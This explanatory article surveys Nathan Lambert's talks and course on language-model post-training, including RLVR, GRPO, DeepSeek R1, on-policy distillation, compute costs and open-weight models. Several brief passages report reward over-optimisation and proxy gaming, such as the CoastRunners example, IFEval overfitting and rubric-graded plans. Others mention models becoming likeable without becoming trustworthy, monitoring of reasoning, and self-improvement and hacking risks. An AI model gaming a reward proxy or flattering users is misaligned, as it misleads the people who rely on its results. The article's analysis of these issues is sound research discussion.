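RLVR also had its own form of over-optimisation. When the team lowered the KL penalty and let the model drift further, its average score usually fell. The 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval, a test with the same 25 types of constraint as the training data, but 24.3 on a new test with different constraints. Meta's 8B chat model dropped about as far. The new constraints may be harder, but Lambert and colleagues suspect that models which do well on IFEval have overfitted to its constraints.

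### The NeurIPS tutorial

In December 2024 Lambert taught part of *Opening the Language Model Pipeline*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to an attendee's notes, *Opening the LLM pipeline* (2025), he taught it with his Ai2 colleagues Kyle Lo and Akshita Bhagia. He re-recorded his part in January as *The state of post-training in 2025*. In it, he sorted post-training methods into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and "reinforcement finetuning", which improves a model on specific tasks and includes RLVR.

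His cost estimates explain why a non-profit could now take part. He guessed that post-training had cost Meta well under $1 million for the first LLaMA, $10 to 20 million for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1. Tülu 3 cost over $1 million, although Ai2 bought no human data for it. He estimated that each preference comparison cost $5 to $20 from a person and less than a cent from an AI judge. At those prices, Tülu 3's 354,192 preference pairs would have cost $1.8 million to $7.1 million from people and less than $3,600 from an AI judge.

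By then the field was mostly discussing o1, the model OpenAI had released in September, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Lambert gave a short talk on it, *The State of Reasoning*, at a side event during NeurIPS. In the January post he expected the first open "replications" of o1 to be ordinary post-training on a larger scale, without the special pretraining and large reinforcement learning runs that he believed OpenAI used. Within weeks, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed that this prediction was too cautious.

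### DeepSeek R1 and GRPO

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with open weights and a paper on its training. The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO has no value model, which makes it cheaper than PPO. For its 405B run, Ai2 had used an 8B value model to save compute, and it suggested GRPO as something to try next. In GRPO, the language model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average:

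A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

A_i is called the advantage of answer i. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two right ones get a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, with a PPO-style limit on the size of each update. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

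DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to its V3 base model, with no SFT at all. The program rewarded correct answers and the use of tags around the reasoning. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, the resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on a single attempt. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to go back and check its own work. But it was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek used four stages:

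1. SFT on a few thousand long, readable reasoning examples, which DeepSeek calls a cold start.
2. GRPO on maths, code and logic problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. A second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning answers that the model from stage 2 had written and a filter had accepted. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
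4. More reinforcement learning, with checkable rewards for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the SALA slides, Lambert credits Tülu 3 with naming RLVR and R1 with making it popular. This is fair, because Ai2 had shown small gains from RLVR at the end of a long training recipe, while DeepSeek showed a huge gain from RLVR and almost nothing else.

### The February 2025 talk

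Lambert gave his reaction at a Seattle research meetup and posted a longer recording as *An unexpected RL Renaissance*. He argued that RLHF had been necessary but not sufficient for ChatGPT, whereas the new kind of reinforcement learning could become the main way to improve language models. He also forecast an "Alpaca moment" for reasoning models, when many groups would copy the leader quickly and cheaply, as they had with chat models in 2023. He expected much deeper results this time because working tools for reinforcement learning now existed and companies had already raised money.

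Before Lambert spoke, DeepSeek had already copied R1's reasoning into six smaller Qwen and Llama models by fine-tuning them on R1's 800,000 examples. Alpaca used the same method with a weaker teacher model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning examples, and it scored higher than o1-preview on competition maths. In June, Lambert opened a talk by remarking that everybody had a reasoning model.

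The forecast of deeper results also came true, though it took until the end of the year. Few groups in the Alpaca period got as far as reinforcement learning. Ai2 trained Olmo 3.1, a fully open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with reinforcement learning for about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and performance was still improving when the team had to stop. The run used about 150,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 12,000 for the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 405B, a model about 12 times the size.

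### Four traits of a reasoning model

In June 2025 Lambert spoke at the AI Engineer World's Fair about what should come after high benchmark scores. Lambert (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Next-Generation Reasoning Models*, separated four traits:

- Skills, or solving self-contained problems. He could never remember the name of CoastRunners, the boat-racing game that researchers use as an example of over-optimisation. OpenAI's o3 found it from a vague description and gave him the download link.
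- Calibration, or matching effort to difficulty. Some reasoning models spent hundreds of tokens, or even a thousand, on 2 + 3. (Calibration more often means how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.)
- Strategy, or choosing a good direction. He gave a new version of R1 a problem from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions, and it started constructing a polynomial at once, without comparing approaches.
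- Abstraction, or breaking a task into parts the model can manage. Programmers were opening ten windows of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and dividing the work among them by hand. He wanted the model to do that itself.

He calls the combination of strategy and abstraction planning. He thought labs would have to train it deliberately, and wrote in a companion post, *A taxonomy for next-generation reasoning models*, that he did not expect it to emerge just from training on hard, multi-step tasks. He proposed having experts write or correct plans of five to ten steps, fine-tuning on those, and then seeing whether reinforcement learning on larger tasks would strengthen good planning. He was optimistic because an expert can write a short plan, whereas almost nobody can write a 10,000-token reasoning trace.

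He modelled this on his account of o1, in which OpenAI spent 12 to 18 months building reasoning traces, with a lot of human data, before behaviours such as backtracking became reliable. OpenAI has not published that history. The o1 example is also a weaker guide because R1-Zero learned to backtrack without any human traces, and planning might emerge in the same way.

His more practical advice for training a reasoning model was to collect questions with verified answers, remove those that the starting model always or never gets right, and build a stable training run. The filter matters because GRPO gives every answer to such questions an advantage of zero. He estimated that the many published refinements to the algorithm added a few percentage points.

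Lambert ended by suggesting that people rename post-training "training". He reasoned that if post-training had used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1, the tenfold increase OpenAI reported for o3 would take it to 10%, and parity was not far off. The 1% was an assumption, and in January he had written that the share for o1-style models could be 40% or more. Outsiders did not know the actual figure, but he was right that post-training's share was rising. In February 2026 the coding company Cursor said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model had taken more compute than pretraining the base model.

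### Can planning be trained?

The most direct evidence comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They extracted research goals from published papers, along with a list of what a good plan for each goal should include. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote plans, a frozen copy of the same model graded them against the lists, and reinforcement learning used the grades as rewards. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. This is good evidence that training can improve how plans look to experts, but it doesn't settle whether the plans work better, because nobody carried them out.

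Progress on long tasks is less direct evidence. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, rates models by the length of task they have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would take. Lambert predicted that better planning would take models from one hour to more than four "in 2026 and on". METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was already nearly five hours, and by late 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His forecast of the capability was, if anything, too slow. His explanation, better planning, is harder to test because labs improved tool use and memory and increased the amount of reinforcement learning over the same period, and they do not publish how much each contributed.

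Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a conference talk, contrasts rapid gains in maths and code, where answers are easy to check, with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions, where feedback is weak or arrives late. Scale AI sells evaluations and training data, so it has an interest in finding such limits, and the abstract's figures on agents quickly went out of date. The difficulty is still real, because a program can check a sum in a millisecond while a bad research plan may take months to fail. Grading plans against a list of criteria avoids the delay, but the grade is a proxy for the plan's quality, which brings back the risk of over-optimisation that Lambert described in 2023.

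### From Quito to a free course

On 11 March 2026 Lambert summarized all this material for newcomers in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), a lecture for the SALA event in Quito, Ecuador, which he could not attend in person. A month later he turned the material into the first lecture of a free video course.

Lambert begins with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base Llama model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 answers in a full sentence, gives Bush's dates in office and stops. Lambert says in *Lecture 1* that SFT teaches this question-and-answer format, and often specific sequences of tokens.

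To illustrate preference tuning, he shows two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. Both are accurate, but one describes the culmination of the Apollo programme and the other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who came home safely. In SFT, a model learns from one good answer, token by token. Preference tuning compares whole answers, so it can teach a model that the simpler one is better for a child, and Lambert thinks this makes models richer and more flexible. RLVR improves a model on questions that a program can check, without an example answer to copy or a judge of style. He says this improvement can carry over to more complex work as an agent.

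He also says the main difficulty with RLHF is over-optimisation, while with RLVR it is whether the gains generalise to other tasks. This is a useful way to remember the difference, but the claim on one slide that RLVR has "no proxy objective" is too strong, because the final number is a proxy for sound reasoning and IFEval's constraints are a proxy for following instructions.

The course follows Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert bought its web domain in May 2024 and wrote it in public. Manning published the 312-page print edition in July 2026, and the online version remains free. He launched the course in April with four lectures and planned ten to fifteen videos:

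- Lecture 1 gives an overview of RLHF and post-training.
- Lecture 2 covers instruction tuning, reward models and rejection sampling.
- Lectures 3 and 4 cover the mathematics of reinforcement learning and then its implementation.
- Later lectures follow other chapters of the book. *Lecture 12*, for example, traces evaluation from few-shot prompts to tests of agents in sandboxes.

In *Q&A 1* (2026), Lambert says that he designed the free course roughly for students early in a master's or doctorate in AI. He later added an optional refresher, *Course Prereqs*, which assumes basic machine learning and some PyTorch, the standard programming library, but no reinforcement learning. He drafted its slides with help from GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. He also uses the reader sessions to correct errors. In *Q&A 2*, he corrects a formula in lecture 7, which covers on-policy distillation, after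 a viewer noticed a missing factor.

### Does RLVR add abilities or draw them out?

Lambert told the Quito audience that "base models determine the ceiling" and that the job of post-training has been to reach it. He calls this the elicitation theory. His example was OLMoE, a small Ai2 model that improved when the team changed only its post-training. Tülu 3 had earlier reported a result consistent with the theory. With identical SFT data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model scored 31.5 on MATH and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 49.4. But Lambert left open whether the recent growth in reinforcement learning elicits more from the base model or teaches it something new.

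Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A base model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%. If RLVR raises the single-attempt rate to 60%, the model is far more useful, even though the base model could already find the answer.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. Training had made some solutions more likely and had lost others altogether.

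*Spurious Rewards* (2025), which Lambert co-wrote, reports an experiment in which a Qwen maths model was trained with random rewards. Its score on a set of 500 MATH problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Since random rewards can't teach mathematics, they seem to have made the model reason in code more often, which it already did before the training. Random rewards did little for Llama and Olmo models. This is strong evidence of elicitation in Qwen, and a good reason to distrust any claim about RLVR that rests on Qwen alone.

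The view still has prominent support. *Rethinking Pretraining*, a 2026 invited talk at MLSys, argues in its abstract that nearly all advanced capabilities ultimately come from pretraining data, citing *s1* among other work.

The best evidence against the elicitation view comes from longer training. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some maths tests, where it was already strong, pass@k at high k barely improved or fell. The model was small and had been trained mostly on maths and code, so it had a lot of room to learn puzzles. The steady improvement of Olmo 3.1 over four weeks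 fits either view, since neither predicts when elicitation should stop producing gains.

Elicitation seems to be the better description of short runs on maths, but a poor one of long runs on tasks the base model has hardly seen. The way GRPO works may explain the difference. It can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes writes, so the model learns nothing directly from a problem when all its attempts fail. But practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on a harder one from practically zero to one in a hundred, after which the model can learn from that problem too. A ceiling measured on the base model before such a run would then be too low.

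## The autumn 2026 talks at Cornell, Harvard and Fireworks Forge

In October 2026 Lambert launched Trillium Labs, a non-profit that aims to produce open post-training recipes. Its Hugging Face page lists one team member. He gave three talks that autumn that bear on whether such an organisation can succeed. His guest lecture at Harvard on 22 October was about whether models should be open. His talk at Fireworks Forge, an event held by a company that runs open models for customers, was about who will pay for them. His seminar at Cornell on 20 November was about the research itself.

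In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) began the Cornell seminar by saying that complete post-training at the frontier is fast becoming too expensive for most groups, much as pretraining seemed to be at the start of 2023. He added that the open literature has had large gaps for years in ideas that will matter in five years or more, and he sees these gaps as an opportunity.

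### From one pipeline to many specialists

The word "post-training" came from OpenAI, which first used it prominently when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Lambert divides the history since InstructGPT into four steps:

- 2022 to 2023: InstructGPT's sequence of SFT, a reward model and PPO.
- 2024: longer recipes, such as those of Llama 3 and Tülu 3. In an earlier version of this history, Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, note that open recipes settled on SFT, DPO and RLVR while closed ones ran many stages of RLHF.
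- 2025: DeepSeek R1, which made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage.
- 2026: MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Its developers trained several specialist models and merged them back into one.

Lambert says post-training recipes changed more in the last year than in the three years before it. They also became more complicated, although he had predicted in 2024 that Meta would reduce its recipe to one algorithm.

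DeepSeek's releases alone show the last step. According to Interconnects, V3 in December 2024 used SFT and GRPO. A year later, for V3.2, DeepSeek trained six specialists with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a single model on their answers, and finished with one GRPO run on mixed tasks. For V4, in April 2026, it trained more than ten specialists and combined them with multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which Xiaomi had introduced in January.

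### How on-policy distillation works

MOPD has three stages:

1. SFT produces one shared model that can follow the chat format and reason at length.
2. Copies of that model become specialists, for example in maths or coding. Each goes through an older kind of recipe, with SFT on its own subject and then reinforcement learning. Xiaomi trained about six.
3. A single student model writes answers to prompts from all the subjects. The maths specialist scores the student's maths answers token by token, the coding specialist scores its code, and the student trains on those scores.

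Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses chess to explain the single-teacher version. Reinforcement learning is like playing a game and finding out only at the end whether you won. Ordinary distillation, in which a student copies a teacher's answers, is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of your own moves.

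The grade comes from comparing two probabilities. Let s be the prompt and the text so far, a the next token, π_θ the student and π_T the teacher. The loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_T) = average over the student's tokens a of [log π_θ(a|s) − log π_T(a|s)]

It is "reverse" because the average runs over tokens that the student would write. Taking the average over the teacher's tokens gives the forward divergence, which ordinary distillation minimises. Computing the full average would mean going through the whole vocabulary at every position. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of his course, presents the cheaper form, which uses only the token that the student actually wrote and treats its score as an advantage, as in GRPO:

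A_t = log π_T(a_t|s_t) − log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

Suppose the student has just made a doubtful step in a proof and has three possible next words:

| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |
| Then | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.6 | +1.10 |

Training makes "So" less likely here if the student writes it, and makes "Wait" more likely if the student writes that instead. The divergence is 0.5 × 1.61 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 1.10, or about 0.58. A single token gives an estimate of 1.61, 0 or −1.10, none of which is close to 0.58, but the estimates are right on average. Lambert's original slide treated the one-token value as equal to the full divergence, and he had to correct this for his students.

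Distillation gives each token its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives all 1,000 tokens of an answer the same one. The student also learns from problems that it always gets wrong, which provide no training signal under GRPO. But the loss is lowest when the student matches its teacher exactly. Distillation can therefore combine the specialists' abilities in one model, but any discovery has to happen earlier, in their own reinforcement learning runs. The method also needs the teacher's probability for text that the student wrote, so it suits teachers whose weights the developer holds.

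Lambert names DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as later users of MOPD. He adds the latest GPT models, without giving a source.

### What post-training costs now

In June 2025 Lambert guessed that post-training would soon use as much compute as pretraining. At Cornell he showed an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, of how Anthropic and OpenAI combined divide their compute. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%.

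The trend in Lambert's chart is well supported. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress had therefore come from post-training. The exact percentages are much less certain. They are an outside firm's estimates, the latest quarters are projections, and Lambert took the chart from a news site that had reproduced it.

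The 55% is also easy to misread, because most of it seems to go to experiments rather than to the training runs that produce a model. In the podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel (2026) puts the labs' split at about 50% research, 10% development and 40% serving users. He uses "development" to mean the training runs that produce a model. His research and development shares add up to 60%, close to the chart's 62% for pretraining and post-training, but this isn't independent confirmation because both sets of figures come from the same firm. If both are right, at least 45 of post-training's 55 percentage points go to experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise finds that final training runs are a small share of research spending at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax.

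The headline figure makes the outlook for open groups look bleaker than it is, because experiments are the largest cost and a published recipe saves other people from repeating many of them.

To show how long individual training tasks are, Lambert used a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, from one day of a production run.

| Kind of task | Median time | Turns |
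|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

These figures are more reliable because the company measured its own system. But they cover only one day at one company, which Lambert does not consider to be at the frontier, and they measure elapsed time, not compute. Lambert is guessing when he says the long tasks use millions of tokens per attempt.

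Long attempts cost money and also slow down learning. A run that waited 93 minutes for each batch of answers could update the model only about 15 times a day. Developers can train on slightly older attempts while the model generates new ones, but they then lose some of the freshness that made on-policy data useful in Ai2's experiments.

Lambert lists two further uses of compute. Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, so another language model has to grade the responses. OpenAI reported in August that monitoring its models' written reasoning added about 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference.

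### Six under-studied questions

The core of the Cornell talk was a list of research questions that Lambert considers "vastly underexplored" in the literature.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and decides what text it sees. After 249 turns of a programming task, an agent has produced far more output than it can usefully reread, so the harness has to drop or summarise some of it. Lambert asks how to design environments for managing that context, and whether they could lead to new ways of using language models.

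Lambert wants to know how character training, in which developers shape a model's personality, affects safety, trust and how widely people adopt the model. The old problem of objective mismatch seems especially hard here because a model can become more likeable and win more comparisons without becoming more trustworthy.

Lambert asks how open groups can make large numbers of environments for training agents with reinforcement learning. An environment consists of a task, a place to attempt it and a way to score the result, such as a faulty program, a sandbox and a set of tests.

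The concern with reasoning efficiency goes back to Lambert's 2025 complaint about models that used hundreds of tokens on 2 + 3. An obvious remedy, a fixed penalty per token, favours short answers but does not suit every problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, minus 0.0001 for each token. It then earns 0.9 if it takes 1,000 tokens and 0.7 if it takes 3,000, but a right answer to a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens earns nothing.

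**Scaling laws for reinforcement learning.** In pretraining, researchers train small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a large run will turn out. Lambert wants an equally principled method for post-training. Without one, nobody could say how much more Ai2's models would have improved if their unfinished runs had continued. A single curve may not fit every task, since performance improved unevenly across tasks in Nvidia's *ProRL* experiment.

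**Multi-agent scaling.** When many models work together, a developer can vary their number, their roles, how they communicate and how much compute each gets. Lambert asks which of these matter most, and researchers have not agreed on an answer.

The best recent evidence is about open environments. Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that the developers of early language models were lucky because people had spent decades writing Wikipedia, answering questions on Stack Exchange and publishing code, and Common Crawl had been archiving the web since 2007. About 60% of GPT-3's training data came from Common Crawl. Post-training needs tasks instead of documents, and nobody had built up a public stock of tasks for other purposes.

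*SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, Xu Chao's Chinese news report on a SemiAnalysis discussion, gives the firm's estimates that the big labs will spend more than $10 billion on data this year and that a single high-quality software task can cost over $10,000. At that price, a set as large as the 29,946 prompts in Tülu 3's RLVR stage would cost about $300 million. Most of those prompts were far simpler than a software task, so the comparison is a better guide to how much the work has changed than to what a non-profit would need to spend.

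Open Athena, the non-profit where Hall works, has tried to do without such purchases. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token. Its developers published all the information needed to reproduce it. By their own evaluation, it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer attributes the gap to a shortage of public data for reinforcement learning and to open training software that is less mature than the labs' own. Snowball supports both Lambert's view that a full recipe is still possible in the open and his worry about how far behind it will be.

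His opening thoughts conflict when applied to this list. A university group can study character training and reasoning efficiency, since small models also have personalities and waste tokens. Scaling laws, and probably multi-agent work, need many large runs, so the cost he warned about could leave those gaps unfilled.

### AI that does AI research

Lambert ended his Cornell talk with recursive self-improvement (RSI), the idea that AI systems will increasingly build their own successors. He discussed how academics should respond, which of his own projects AI could almost do alone, which parts of science will last, and how his job had changed during the year.

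He had debated the evidence two months earlier with Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert (2026) said that people at the labs seemed more alarmed than the public information would suggest. He wanted to know how much of their alarm came from evidence and how much from changes in the labs' culture. Denain doubted that the labs had a decisive secret result. In the published material, he was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. Some of that growth, though, might only reflect researchers switching from ChatGPT.

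Spending that doubles every month grows 64-fold in six months. That growth is good evidence that researchers find the tool valuable, but weak evidence about how fast they make discoveries. Denain still thought the public evidence was enough to take the feedback loop seriously, and Lambert said that AI carried very real risks. Both were unsure about the timing.

Post-training seems more exposed to automation than many fields. In his course, Lambert connects recursive self-improvement (RSI) to synthetic data, which replaced slow-to-collect human labels. A model can now write the data, grade the answers and change the training code. It can't shorten a 93-minute rollout, but it may make better choices about which rollouts to run.

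### Harvard: the case for openness

Lambert (2026) gave the talk *Open Language Models* to a Harvard course on AI safety. He began by distinguishing open-weight models from open-source models, which also release their training data and code. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are open-weight, while Olmo and Marin, the project behind Snowball, are open source. Nvidia's Nemotron models are somewhere in between because the company releases much, but not all, of their data.

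Downloadable weights often come with conditions. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Qwen uses Apache 2.0, which both let people modify and sell the model freely. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 and earn more than $20 million. Other licences require branding, such as "Built with Llama", or forbid certain uses. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma allowed Google to restrict use remotely, but it moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0. Lambert does not count these custom licences as open source, and notes that courts have tested few of their terms.

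Lambert listed several motives for wanting open models, including profit and a belief that nobody should control such a powerful technology. His own reasons are mainly scientific. He thinks open models help people study AI, which supports safety and long-term innovation. He also thinks the United States is losing influence over the research community by keeping its models closed. He wants to share the benefits widely too, and he admits that openness was a way to stand out when he was new to language models.

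Concentration of power is a stronger argument for open weights now than it was when he began. Patel estimates that about a third of the AI compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Open weights let other people use and study capable models without either company's permission, though they do little to spread the compute needed to train new ones.

The most serious safety objection to open weights is that a developer can't recall them once people have downloaded them, whereas it can withdraw a hosted model or block an abusive customer. Licence terms will not deter a criminal, and users can train a model to stop refusing requests. The objection became pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with very strong hacking abilities. Critics argued that the world's software would not be secure by the time an open-weight equivalent appeared, and that many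 groups could then use that model for attacks. Lambert replied in *Interconnects* that this argument based one broad policy on too many unknowns, and that the policy could itself leave defenders less prepared.

His reply is a good argument against a general ban on open weights, since defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but it is less convincing on timing. If Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag holds for hacking, defenders have about four months after the first closed model with a dangerous ability before an open model has it too. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly they can repair old systems. Delaying a particular model, or releasing it only to defenders, might be justified even if a ban is not.

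### Fireworks Forge: who pays for the next model

Open models also need funding. At Fireworks Forge, Lambert said that many companies were converging on the same product, in which they post-train an open model for a customer and then run it. The customer gets a cheaper model suited to its work and keeps control of it.

Demand appears to be growing quickly. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) charts near-exponential growth in the tokens that companies such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI process. In early November, Fireworks announced that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customised models alone, and Lambert expected its daily total to be well above 100 trillion. The companies choose what to disclose, and he calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Token counts also don't show whether anyone is making a profit.

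The weakness is that a permissive licence lets a company earn money by running a model without paying its developer, so revenue from serving today's models does not fund new ones. Companies that run open models also have to compete for chips with buyers who can afford more than the usual price. Patel says that a megawatt of compute normally costs $10 to 15 million, that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one, and that SpaceX has sold capacity for $25 million or more.

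Revenue-sharing licences are one response. When Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo under such a licence on 1 December, Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, said he did not yet know whether the arrangement was working for the labs that had tried it, but that it was crucial to find out. Amazon and Nvidia have another reason to pay for open models, because both make AI chips and cheap models increase demand for chips. This incentive can support good releases for years, but only while it suits the companies' other business.

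Interconnects has argued that a consortium is the only stable long-term way to fund open models near the frontier, and describes Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition as one wealthy company's attempt to start such a consortium. There is a smaller public precedent in Switzerland, where, according to Mozilla, a consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.
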